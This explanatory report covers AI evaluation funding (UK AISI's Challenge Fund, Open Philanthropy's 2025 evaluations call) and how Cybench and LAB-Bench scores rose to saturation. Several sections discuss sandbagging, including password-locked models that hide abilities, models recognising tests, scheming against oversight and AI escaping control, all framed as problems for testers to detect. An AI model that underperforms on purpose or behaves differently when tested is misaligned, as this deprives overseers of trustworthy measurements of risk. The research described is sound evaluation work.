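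In July 2026 the government announced that it was scrapping DSIT, and AI policy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office.

### The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

AISI opened its £5 million Challenge Fund three weeks after the change of name. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists its four priorities:

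- safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model;
- control, which limits the harm that an AI system could do even if it tried;
- alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend;
- societal resilience, which was the theme of the Systemic Safety Grants.

Three of the four are about AI systems themselves, work that the earlier scheme had excluded. Universities and nonprofits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Each shortlisted applicant worked with an AISI staff member, called a research sponsor, to improve the proposal before the final decision. Anthropic offered its applicants similar help, though AISI has no models of its own to protect.

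Evaluation could qualify under the fund's priorities, though it was not a separate one. A researcher who designs a safeguard, for example, has to test whether people can get around it. techUK (2025), the trade association for British technology companies, described the fund as also supporting research into testing methods.

The fund was awkward for small organizations at first because it paid them only when a project ended. After complaints, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears and published guidance on costs, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The fund had received over a hundred applications in its first three months. The budget was enough for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum.

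The UK government had promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, but the notice from DSIT (2025), last edited on 27 October, lists no awards. Without a list of winners, outsiders cannot tell how much of the £5 million went to evaluation research.

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched with partners in July 2025, is much larger. Its £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, pays for alignment research rather than evaluations, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. But at least one of its 60 projects overlaps with evaluation. *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), from the German research institute ELLIS Institute Tübingen, describes a two-year study of whether models can detect that they are being tested.

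## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call on capability evaluations

Open Philanthropy launched its second call on evaluations around the start of February 2025, while people were still building tests for the UK bounty. Some accounts date the call to 2024, but on 5 February 2025 Open Philanthropy added a note to the page of its 2023 call describing the new one as "recently launched". The deadline was 1 April. Open Philanthropy announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that anyone, including companies and individuals, could apply for between $200,000 and $5 million.

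Open Philanthropy gave no overall budget for the call on capability evaluations. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a concurrent call for technical safety research, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*.

Catherine Brewer wrote most of the evaluations call, working with Alex Lawsen. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AISI, commented on drafts. Brewer and Lawsen took several of the call's research questions from a list that AISI had published for academics, which is partly why Open Philanthropy's funding priorities overlapped with AISI's.

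### What had changed since 2023

Experts still disagreed about how capable AI would become. Coefficient Giving cites a 2023 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2048, but did not expect a 50% chance of it automating every occupation until 2120. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 72-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the survey worded the question.

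In 2023 Open Philanthropy criticized benchmarks as too remote from real work. By 2025 it had funded some that were closer, and its new concern was saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best AI score had been 56% before OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.7%. Experts with doctorates scored 69.7%.

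Evaluators also had trouble interpreting scores. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change a model's result, and nobody could predict with much confidence how the same model would perform with better tools or how its successor would perform. Open Philanthropy compared evaluations to snapshots that show current capabilities but are poor guides to future ones.

The third problem was that outside testers had too little access to models. Open Philanthropy expected this to get worse as companies tightened security. Measures that prevent the theft of a model's weights also tend to prevent outside testers from examining them.

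### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

Most dangerous-capability tests in use in 2025 were better at ruling a risk out than at ruling it in. Evaluators rule a risk out when a model does so badly that it very probably could not cause the harm, and rule it in when the model does so well that the score is compelling evidence that it could.

Ruling out a dangerous capability and confirming one call for different tests. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack. They start with an easy test that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 17%, because so many harmless models pass. On a much harder test, 60% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones might pass. Passing that test would raise the chance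 from 10% to about 77%, while failing it would lower the chance only to about 4%.

Easy tests were useful while models failed them, because failing helped rule out dangerous capabilities. Once every new model passes, an easy test can no longer do this, and passing was never strong evidence that a model was dangerous. Anthropic similarly found in 2024 that experts usually did not consider high scores sufficient grounds for worry.

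Harder questions alone would not be enough to rule a risk in. Coefficient Giving also lists broader testing, determined efforts to find the upper limit of a model's performance, testing after release, and close work with specialists in the relevant field. A company can do less of this if it promises to take precautions as soon as it can no longer rule a risk out. That policy is cautious, but it will sometimes require precautions for harmless models, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to drop it.

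One reader of the launch announcement thought that better tests would not help. He called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that benchmarks such as Cybench, which tests hacking, and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, could not inform decisions. Open Philanthropy's representative conceded that companies were not the main audience for the results and that, in the long term, voluntary frameworks should not govern decisions about releasing models. The representative called Cybench and RE-Bench useful but imperfect proxies that would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them.

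The reply is in some tension with the call, which opens by citing if-then commitments as a leading reason to want better tests. If voluntary commitments are only a stopgap, the case for the funding depends on governments eventually using the results, and in early 2025 few governments had rules that relied on such results.

### Benchmarks tied to a threat

The first of the call's three strands sought new benchmarks. The 2023 call had covered any consequential work, including office tasks, but the 2025 call required applicants to connect their benchmark tasks to a threat model, a specific account of how an AI system could lead to a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy named four kinds of ability it was most interested in.

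Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far AI could automate the work of top AI researchers and engineers, since a system that did this well could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to adapt. It also expected AI research to be automated before other sciences. Machine learning experiments give quick feedback, need little physical equipment and produce plenty of training data, and AI companies have strong financial reasons to automate them. A benchmark of AI research could therefore give early warning of automation in chemistry or weapons research.

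The second ability was adapting quickly to unfamiliar adversarial environments, such as a new competitive game, a live cyberattack or a contest for money and resources. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control would need to out-plan opponents in situations it was not trained for. Testing models on a new game partly addresses Open Philanthropy's 2023 doubts about games, because a model cannot win by recalling known strategies, but this still assumes that performance in the game predicts performance in real conflicts.

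Abilities that help a model undermine human oversight came next. These were scheming, persuasion and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it.

For cyberattacks, Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that covered the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to breaking in, moving through the network and stealing or destroying something. It asked applicants to relate scores to what particular attackers can do. A minister would find it more useful to know that a model has the abilities of a criminal gang, but not of a state intelligence service, than to know that it solved 40% of the tasks.

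Biological weapons were not among the four, although both Anthropic and the AI Safety Fund had put them near the top of their lists. Applicants could propose benchmarks for other abilities, including biological ones, if they showed that a catastrophe would require those abilities. The benchmarks also had to test agents, so a question-and-answer test of virology was ineligible.

Open Philanthropy asked for much harder tasks in 2025 than in 2023. In 2023, at least one task had to take a typical expert a few hours. Under the 2025 call, tasks should challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, because models improve quickly even on difficult tests. The best models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out, and o3 had reached 25% by the time of the call.

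Tasks this long make comparison with people expensive. If five experts each attempt twenty tasks that take three days each, a team has to pay for 300 days of work. At $2,000 a day, that comes to $600,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks, and few world-class experts are free for 60 working days. Open Philanthropy listed human comparisons as a bonus rather than a requirement, along with compatibility with AISI's Inspect software and finely graded scoring. Finely graded scoring had been a priority in 2023 as one of the "three Cs".

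The call required builders to keep a representative set of tasks private and measure how much better models did on the published ones. A large difference suggests that a model has seen the published tasks in training. Builders also had to document the model, the prompts, the agent software and any extra training they used.

Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of the general skills behind them. For example, it preferred a hacking test to a coding test, and a test of the hardest step in an attack to either. This focus helps evaluators establish that a model poses a risk, but it also limits what a benchmark can reveal, because threat models include only dangers that someone has already thought of.

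### Three questions about the science of evaluation

The second strand funded research on how to run and interpret tests. Coefficient Giving lists dozens of open questions, three of which show why a score alone means little.

One question is how much a model's score improves with more elicitation, the work engineers do to improve its prompts and tools. If the score on a hacking test levels off after 40 hours of this work, a tester who spends 50 has probably found something close to the model's limit. If it is still rising after 500 hours, the 50-hour score badly understates what thousands of users will get out of the model in the year after its release.

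The evidence so far suggests that the curve differs from one model to the next. In one set of experiments, further training raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while improvements to the agent software made no statistically significant difference. With o1-preview, METR found that changing the agent software helped a lot. An evaluator therefore cannot work out how much effort is enough for one model and reuse the answer for another.

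The same question affects when to retest a model. Companies usually test models before release, but people keep inventing better prompts and tools for models already in use. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which of these improvements should prompt new testing and how to detect them.

Another question was whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. AISI's tiered testing relies on this, since it reserves slower tests for models whose automated results look worrying. Coefficient Giving cites research on "observational scaling laws" as a promising start. Researchers collected many models' scores on many benchmarks and found that three factors could summarize them. Each factor rose by a roughly constant amount every time the computing power used in training doubled. In principle, a tester could estimate a new model's three factors from cheap tests and then predict its score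 on an expensive one.

An ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an agent has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it finishes the task about 11% of the time. If its rate per step rises to 95%, it finishes about 60% of the time. The underlying skill improved gradually, but the score on the whole task jumped. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of scoring explains all sudden gains or whether some abilities do emerge abruptly in larger models. If some do, cheap tests may miss the abilities that matter most.

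There are also practical reasons for doubt. AISI found that results vary between kinds of hacking, and once developers know which cheap tests trigger the expensive ones, they have a reason to manipulate their scores on the cheap tests.

That leads to a third question, how to detect deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging". A developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test. A model might also hold back by itself if it recognized the test and had a goal that a high score would interfere with. In both cases, the low score may lead the tester to rule out a real risk.

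Researchers study this with password-locked models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. Because they can measure how well a model does with the password, they know how much ability it is hiding without it. They can then compare methods by how much of that ability each one recovers without the password. In one such experiment, fine-tuning, a short course of further training, recovered hidden abilities efficiently.

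That result is encouraging for testers, but researchers built the locked models to hide their abilities in one particular way, and a model that learned to hide them on its own might respond differently to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also requires permission to train the model further, which outside testers often lack. Open Philanthropy asked whether fine-tuning a model to change its score on one test changes its scores on others. If it does not, a tester with several different tests of the same ability has a fair chance of catching a manipulated model.

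### Levels of access and proof without disclosure

The third strand covered what outside testers need from companies. Coefficient Giving lists several levels of model access. Each level lets a tester do more than the one before, but usually makes the model harder to protect.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard interface | Answers to prompts, as any customer would get | Shows what the public can do with the model |
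| Helpful-only model | A version without training to refuse | Shows abilities that refusals hide |
| Log probabilities | How likely the model rates each possible next word | Gives a finer measure than right or wrong |
| Fine-tuning | The chance to train the model further | Helps uncover hidden abilities |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it works | Lets the tester look for signs of deception |
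| Full weights | The whole model | Allows any test, but a copy could be stolen |

Nobody had worked out which of these levels each kind of test needs. Without an agreed standard, testers had little leverage in negotiations, because a company could call any request excessive. Open Philanthropy also wanted research on how to test models that companies use only internally, and on legal protection for testers.

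Open Philanthropy asked in particular what would hinder outside testing at security levels SL-3 and SL-4. On this scale for protecting model weights, SL-3 should withstand organized criminals and SL-4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states. At those levels, a company may not be able to give outsiders any access to the weights.

Verifiable auditing could get around that problem. The idea is that a developer proves a test result without handing over the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, it would work roughly like this:

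1. The developer publishes a "commitment", a short string computed from the model's weights. It reveals nothing useful about them, and the developer could not produce the same string from different weights.
2. The tester sends the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model on them and returns the answers, with a proof that the committed weights produced those answers.
4. The tester checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

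The proof prevents a developer from secretly using a weaker model for the test. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would also have to prove that the answers they receive come from the committed weights. The proof does not show whether the test was a good one or whether anyone made a serious effort at elicitation. An agent that browses the web also depends on pages outside the model, which the calculation does not cover.

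The bigger obstacle is the amount of computing required. Producing a proof has typically taken more than a thousand times as much computing as running the model, and in 2026 researchers were still working to reduce this for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that "significant breakthroughs would be required" and asked what hardware a model with a trillion parameters would need.

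Secure enclaves are closer to practical use. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, and the chip can sign a statement of which program ran inside it. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and both receive only the result they agreed on. This protects both the model and the test, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker and rely on nobody breaking the enclave's security. Open Philanthropy also listed homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

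### What applicants proposed

A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy program officer published *Evals projects I'd like to see*. The officer wrote that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but that there was still "lots of low-hanging fruit" in the other two strands. The officer was most excited about access and security, and did not think the field was prepared for stricter security. Companies had no good plans for giving testers access safely, and testers did not yet know what to ask companies for.

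The imbalance isn't very surprising. After the 2023 call, some teams knew how to build benchmarks and describe them to this funder. The access strand needed people who understood both cryptography and AI testing, or who could get companies to cooperate. Some of the work was also hard to recognize as a project. The officer's suggestions included comparing testing by companies, governments and trusted third parties, and setting standards for reporting how much effort went into a test. Both are closer to policy analysis than to the machine learning papers most applicants write.

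Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for an expression of interest that should take no more than an hour, then asked the promising ones for a full proposal that should take two to six hours. Proposing an unusual idea therefore took little work, but most applicants rejected at the first stage got no feedback, so a team that had a good idea about access but described it poorly would probably not have learned what was wrong.

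Some readers may also have overlooked the announcement. One commenter on the launch post had mistaken it for an anonymous user's reaction to the news because the posting account used only initials, whereas the technical safety call had three named co-authors whom the commenter recognized.

Some of the suggested research on elicitation carried the risk that had worried critics of the 2023 call. A reader commented on the officer's post that measuring which improvements raise a model's performance most would also help companies build stronger models. The reader preferred to take an old model and trace how much later techniques had improved it. The officer liked that idea but thought that work on current models would give a better sense of their limits. The officer also thought that people outside the leading companies were unlikely to speed up progress much, though it might make sense to keep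 the methods private. The officer is probably right that the effect would be small, since companies run such experiments constantly. But other testers cannot use private methods, and the lack of shared methods was one of the problems the strand was meant to solve.

### The grants

It is hard to say how much money the call distributed, because only one grant record clearly ties an award to it. That record, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, describes a gift of $3,390,000 over three years, made in June 2025, for a team led by Dawn Song to build a benchmark of the full kill chain. The description of the benchmark matches Open Philanthropy's request almost word for word.

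Other awards match the call's themes, but their descriptions don't mention it. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,922,145 to Stanford University for "robust AI benchmarks" in the same month. Open Philanthropy gave $615,000 to the University of Illinois for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs in third-party evaluation. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists $10,943,400 for OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without seeing it. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million for Canary, an effort by the research organization RAND to develop better evaluation methods and test models for dangerous abilities. The smallest award, listed in Good Ventures' *Francis Rhys Ward — AI Control Project*, paid for a study of whether models can secretly underperform on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine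 learning engineering.

| Recipient | Strand it fits | Amount | Period | Link to the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Benchmarks | $3,390,000 | Three years | Stated in the grant record |
| Stanford University | Benchmarks or science of evaluation | $1,922,145 | Not stated | Possible: the amount is within the call's range |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Science of evaluation | $20,000 | Not stated | Unlikely: a tenth of the minimum |
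| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Access | $615,000 | Two years | Possible: the amount is within the call's range |
| OpenMined | Access | $10,943,400 | Two years | Doubtful: more than twice the maximum, and it follows a 2023 grant |
| RAND | Benchmarks and science of evaluation | $10 million | Three years | Doubtful: twice the maximum, and the governance team recommended it |

The date of an award is not enough to identify the call it came from, since Good Ventures recorded Kang's April 2025 grant for hacking benchmarks under the 2023 call.

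If the two access grants came from the call, access work received $11.6 million from it, more than three times as much as the Berkeley benchmark, even though access was one of the strands short of proposals. Nearly all of that went to OpenMined for Open Philanthropy's biggest piece of work on access. Open Philanthropy had already funded OpenMined, which had built a working demonstration of secure enclaves for evaluation.

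Most of this research is unfinished. OpenMined's grant runs until about the middle of 2027 and Berkeley's until about the middle of 2028. Three years gives Song's team time to build realistic networks and the attacks on them, but the benchmark will have to challenge models built after the team designed it.

Open Philanthropy advised people whose ideas did not fit the evaluations call to try its governance or technical safety calls. The organization, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the governance call on 25 January 2026. It planned to spend more on AI governance that year, but wanted its staff to spend less time on the call and more on finding gaps and filling them directly.

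## Cybench and LAB-Bench: from grant to system card

Most of the work that Open Philanthropy funded in 2025 is unfinished, but two benchmarks from its 2023 call are already in use. Cybench, made by a Stanford team, tests hacking, and LAB-Bench, made by the research nonprofit FutureHouse, tests practical biology research. Each maker received about $2.9 million. Government testers ran both benchmarks on new models in late 2024. By February 2026, Anthropic's best model was solving every Cybench task the company gave it.

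### Borrowed hacking contests

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) combines 40 existing tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions (HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert) held between 2022 and 2024. Earlier test sets for AI had used contests for school and university students. The tasks fall into six categories, including breaking ciphers, attacking websites and taking programs apart to see how they work. For each task, an agent gets a short description and some files, and runs commands on a computer loaded with security tools. It scores 1 if it finds a hidden piece of text and 0 if it doesn't.

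Reusing contest tasks takes less work than creating new ones, though the team still had to write a solution script for each because many published challenges no longer run. The competitions were also recent, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the tested models.

The competitions also supplied a measure of each task's difficulty, the first solve time, which is how long the contest had been running when the first human team found the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They are a better measure than the usual points, which organizers assign before anyone has tried the task. But they reflect the fastest team, and a task can look hard because the strong teams started with something else. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2025 call that the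 hardest Cybench tasks take people days. Slower teams may well have needed days, but only one task has a first solve time above eight hours.

Zhang's team expected most tasks to be too hard for the models of 2024, so it divided them into subtasks that earn partial credit. In one task, an agent has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. The agent answers five questions in order: which file contains the account details, which file contains the flaw, which operator in the code is at fault, what kind of value gets past it, and what the flag is. GPT-4o got only the second question wrong, for a score of 0.8. It could continue because the answer to the second question appears in the third. Partial credit therefore measures how well an agent does with hints, and a high subtask score doesn't mean that the agent nearly solved the task alone.

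The team gave each of eight models one attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), GPT-4o five, and o1-preview and Claude 3 Opus four each. No model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With partial credit, o1-preview ranked first, completing 46.8% of subtasks. Open Philanthropy had specifically wanted partial credit, but it had little influence on how people used the benchmark, because the scores that government testers and Anthropic later published are for whole tasks.

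### Practical biology in multiple choice

LAB-Bench tests skills that biologists use at work, whereas most earlier science benchmarks tested textbook knowledge. FutureHouse released 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories and kept another set private. Three categories cover looking up information in research papers (LitQA2), their supplementary files (SuppQA) and biological databases (DbQA). The other five cover reading figures, reading tables, working with DNA and protein sequences, finding faults in laboratory procedures, and planning how to clone a piece of DNA.

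A model may decline to answer by choosing "insufficient information", so it gets three scores. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy is 45%, its coverage is 60%, and its precision, which counts only attempted questions, is 75%. A cautious model can have high precision and low accuracy, and which matters more depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

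FutureHouse also had biologists with doctoral-level training answer the questions, which makes the scores easier to interpret. The comparison was not quite even, because in FutureHouse's original set-up only the biologists could use outside tools, such as software for handling DNA sequences.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2*, a paper on LAB-Bench's successor, that the original questions on sequences, laboratory procedures and databases were very difficult for 2024 models. The database questions were among the hardest because models then had little access to search tools. The team, which includes several of LAB-Bench's original makers, also admits to compromises in the benchmark. Its multiple-choice format made grading easy. Its questions included DNA sequences in the text, although biologists usually work from files, and supplied figures that a researcher would first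 have to find in a paper.

### The government tests of late 2024

In autumn 2024, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart at NIST, the federal standards agency, got access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute ran Cybench and LAB-Bench, and the British one used its own 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The two institutes repeated the exercise in December with OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

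For Cybench, the American institute gave each model ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This suits hacking, because an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it hasn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the tasks and o1-preview solved 35%. In the second round, o1 solved 45% and the best older model solved 35%.

Cybench has only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the standard error on o1's score was 8 points. The gap between o1 and the other models could be partly luck. But o1 solved every task that any other model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. It also did better on tasks that humans had solved faster. It solved all 11 tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less, seven of the 13 that had taken between 20 and 75 minutes, and none of the 16 that had taken longer.

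These scores are much higher than the Stanford team's for the same models. Zhang's team found that o1-preview solved 10% of tasks in a single attempt, while US AISI found that it solved 25.8%. US AISI had moved the tasks into Inspect, the British testing software, fixed bugs in some of them and allowed 100 steps instead of 15. Every model's success rate was significantly lower when US AISI counted only the tasks solved within 15 steps. The original paper's score therefore understated o1-preview's capability.

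The American institute ran the main LAB-Bench tests on five of the eight categories. It let models use programming tools for the questions on sequences and cloning because the human experts had access to such tools. It also required the models to answer every question, and scored questions the experts had declined to answer as random guesses.

| Category | Public questions | Skill | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
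|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Working with DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better | Somewhat worse |
| TableQA | 244 | Reading tables in papers | Similar | Similar |
| FigQA | 181 | Reading figures in papers | Worse | Worse |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding faults in laboratory procedures | Worse | Worse |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning multi-step cloning | Worse | Worse on single answers |

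On cloning, o1 matched the experts when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The institute did not try this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

US AISI also checked whether models were getting answers by eliminating unlikely options. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself, and scores generally fell. Some of the fall came from near misses. For example, o1 gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the correct answer was 379, which counted as wrong. With multiple choice, a model that is off by one can still pick the nearest option.

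Both institutes stated in their reports that the findings don't indicate whether a model is safe to release. The American institute added that it was unsure how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk, because it had no laboratory studies of people using the model.

### Scores in the companies' system cards

A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic ran Cybench on several successive models, and the results give the clearest record of how quickly the benchmark stopped being useful. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic placed Cybench after its own suite of hacking challenges.

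| Model and release date | Tester | Tasks solved, single attempt | Tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | 17.5% | Not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI | 34.5% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic | 89% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | 96% | Not reported |
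| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic | 100% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | 100% | Not reported |

The last four scores come from *Section 3*, an online digest of the hacking chapter in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the digest, Anthropic could run only 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure. Mythos Preview solved at least 11 of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, even if all five missing tasks were among them, while o1 had solved none of the 16.

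Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about a year and a half after the first version of the Cybench paper. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the card, Anthropic treated all current hacking benchmarks as saturated and wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression." In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic said Cybench was no longer informative enough. Zhang's team had intended the benchmark to remain relevant for years and designed it so that others could add harder tasks.

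It is hard to say how much of the rise came from models memorizing solutions. Nearly half the tasks were too new to be in the training data of most models tested in 2024, but by 2026 all the tasks were between two and four years old. The competitions had published detailed solutions, so newer models may have seen them in training. UK AISI checked for this effect by comparing public and private challenges. It found slightly lower scores on the private ones but had too few tasks to be sure of the reason. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because Anthropic's later models kept improving on newer hacking tests.

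Models caught up with human experts on some parts of LAB-Bench sooner than on others. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving counted it among the benchmarks that were saturated or close to it, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten the experts in two of five categories. That seems premature, since models were still clearly worse than people in the other three. Later in 2025, results from Anthropic and from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, showed models passing the human score on cloning. Laurent and colleagues cite these results but repeat the original paper's warning about the reliability of the human scores in that category. They also report that the database questions remain difficult for current models.

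Companies mostly used parts of LAB-Bench. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting biological and chemical tests proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), describes how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. OpenAI wrote in its o3 report that it wanted to make the test harder and more realistic. The change fixed the weakness the American institute had found, but scores on OpenAI's version are not comparable with anyone else's ProtocolQA scores.

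### Reported, used as evidence, or written into a rule

A benchmark influences a company least when the company only reports the score. It has more influence when the company uses the score as evidence in judging what a model can do, and the most when the company's safety framework requires a precaution once a model reaches a certain score.

| Degree of uptake | Cybench | LAB-Bench |
|---|---|---|
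| Score reported | Yes, by the American institute and Anthropic | Yes, by the American institute and, in altered form, by OpenAI |
| Score used as evidence about abilities | Yes: Anthropic tracked progress with it until early 2026 | Probably, through OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA |
| Score written into a safety framework | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Anthropic said it could no longer track progress with existing benchmarks, which implies that it had been using them, including Cybench, to do so. OpenAI's use of ProtocolQA is weaker evidence, because OpenAI bases its biological risk ratings on several tests. Still, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA to make it more realistic, so it presumably meant to learn something from it.

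At the time of o1, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower (OpenAI, 2024). Staff assigned these ratings by weighing evidence, so no particular benchmark score would have blocked a release. Whether a model had reached Anthropic's ASL-3 was also a judgment. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, and *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes the company for not having defined dangerous hacking ability at any of its safety levels when its models exhausted the available tests.

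There are good reasons to keep scores out of the rules. A score depends heavily on how a tester sets up the agent, as the two results for o1-preview show, so a company could stay under a numerical threshold by testing badly. A high score also may not show that a model is dangerous. Coefficient Giving says Cybench measures an early stage of the hacking abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and notes that it doesn't test whether a model can discover the most valuable kind of previously unknown flaw. But a rule without numbers leaves the company to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. The models went from failing most Cybench tasks to solving all of them in about 14 months, and nothing in Anthropic's framework required the company to act in response.

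### What came next, and who pays

Some of the replacements are larger public benchmarks. CyberGym, which Anthropic reported beside Cybench, has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known flaw in real open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% on it. By September 2026, Anthropic highlighted four other hacking tests in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Two of these names refer to real software, a version of the Firefox browser and a service that searches for bugs in open-source programs, whereas Cybench used puzzles designed to be solvable.

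Simulated company networks also test whether an agent can link many steps together, which contest tasks leave out. US AISI and UK AISI had asked for this in 2024, when they listed moving between machines, staying hidden from defenders and keeping a foothold in a network among the abilities their tests did not cover well. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to Berkeley pays for such work. A realistic network is expensive to build and needs maintenance, so these tests are likely to depend on large grants, governments and the AI companies.

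Models cannot have trained on private tests written by experts. Internal and external specialists wrote the British institute's 32 private challenges at public expense, and Anthropic has its own. The British difficulty scale ran from a technically able beginner to a well-resourced state, but most of the 2024 tasks were at the two lowest levels, beginner and apprentice, and none were at the highest. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes some of the institute's findings from testing and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Private tasks are still harder for outsiders to check than Cybench, whose code and data anyone can download.

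In biology, LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks and fixes several faults of the original. Models have to write their own answers. Some questions give them a whole paper, or nothing at all, where LAB-Bench supplied the relevant figure. The cloning tasks, the category closest to a full experiment, now ask for a complete plan, which a program checks by simulating the experiment. There are only 14 of them, so each is worth about seven percentage points of the category score. Scores are 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Most of the people who made LABBench2 work at Edison Scientific, a company, so part of the cost of updating the benchmark has probably passed from a philanthropy to a business.

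Uplift studies are the most direct replacement, and both institutes recommended them. The American institute reasoned that a multiple-choice test is useful while it exposes large gaps in a model's knowledge, but that once a model matches experts, only a trial in which people attempt laboratory work will show how much the model helps. Anthropic has paid for at least one uplift trial, on acquiring and planning biological weapons, and reported it with Claude 4. The industry-run AI Safety Fund is paying for others.

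### Can a reader interpret the scores?

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and nonprofits. It is a checklist for company reports, with a three-page template. Among other things, a report should explain:

- which threat a test is relevant to, and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out;
- how many questions there are, and how the company graded the answers;
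- which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards switched on, and what it did to get the best performance;
- how uncertain the scores are, and how many times the company ran the test;
- who the human experts were, and how their conditions differed from the model's;
- what the company concludes, and what evidence would change its mind.

STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could meet every requirement with a poor benchmark. But a reader with all this information could at least notice that the benchmark is poor.

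US AISI's LAB-Bench results for o1 predate STREAM but would do well on most of its criteria. US AISI reports the number of questions in each category, the software the models could use, the margins of error, and the results with and without tools. It states that the version of o1 it tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. Its reporting on the human comparison is weaker, since it describes the experts only as having doctoral-level knowledge. It also didn't set a threshold for concern in advance, so readers learn that o1 did worse than experts at four kinds of task and about as well at a fifth, but not whether that is reassuring.

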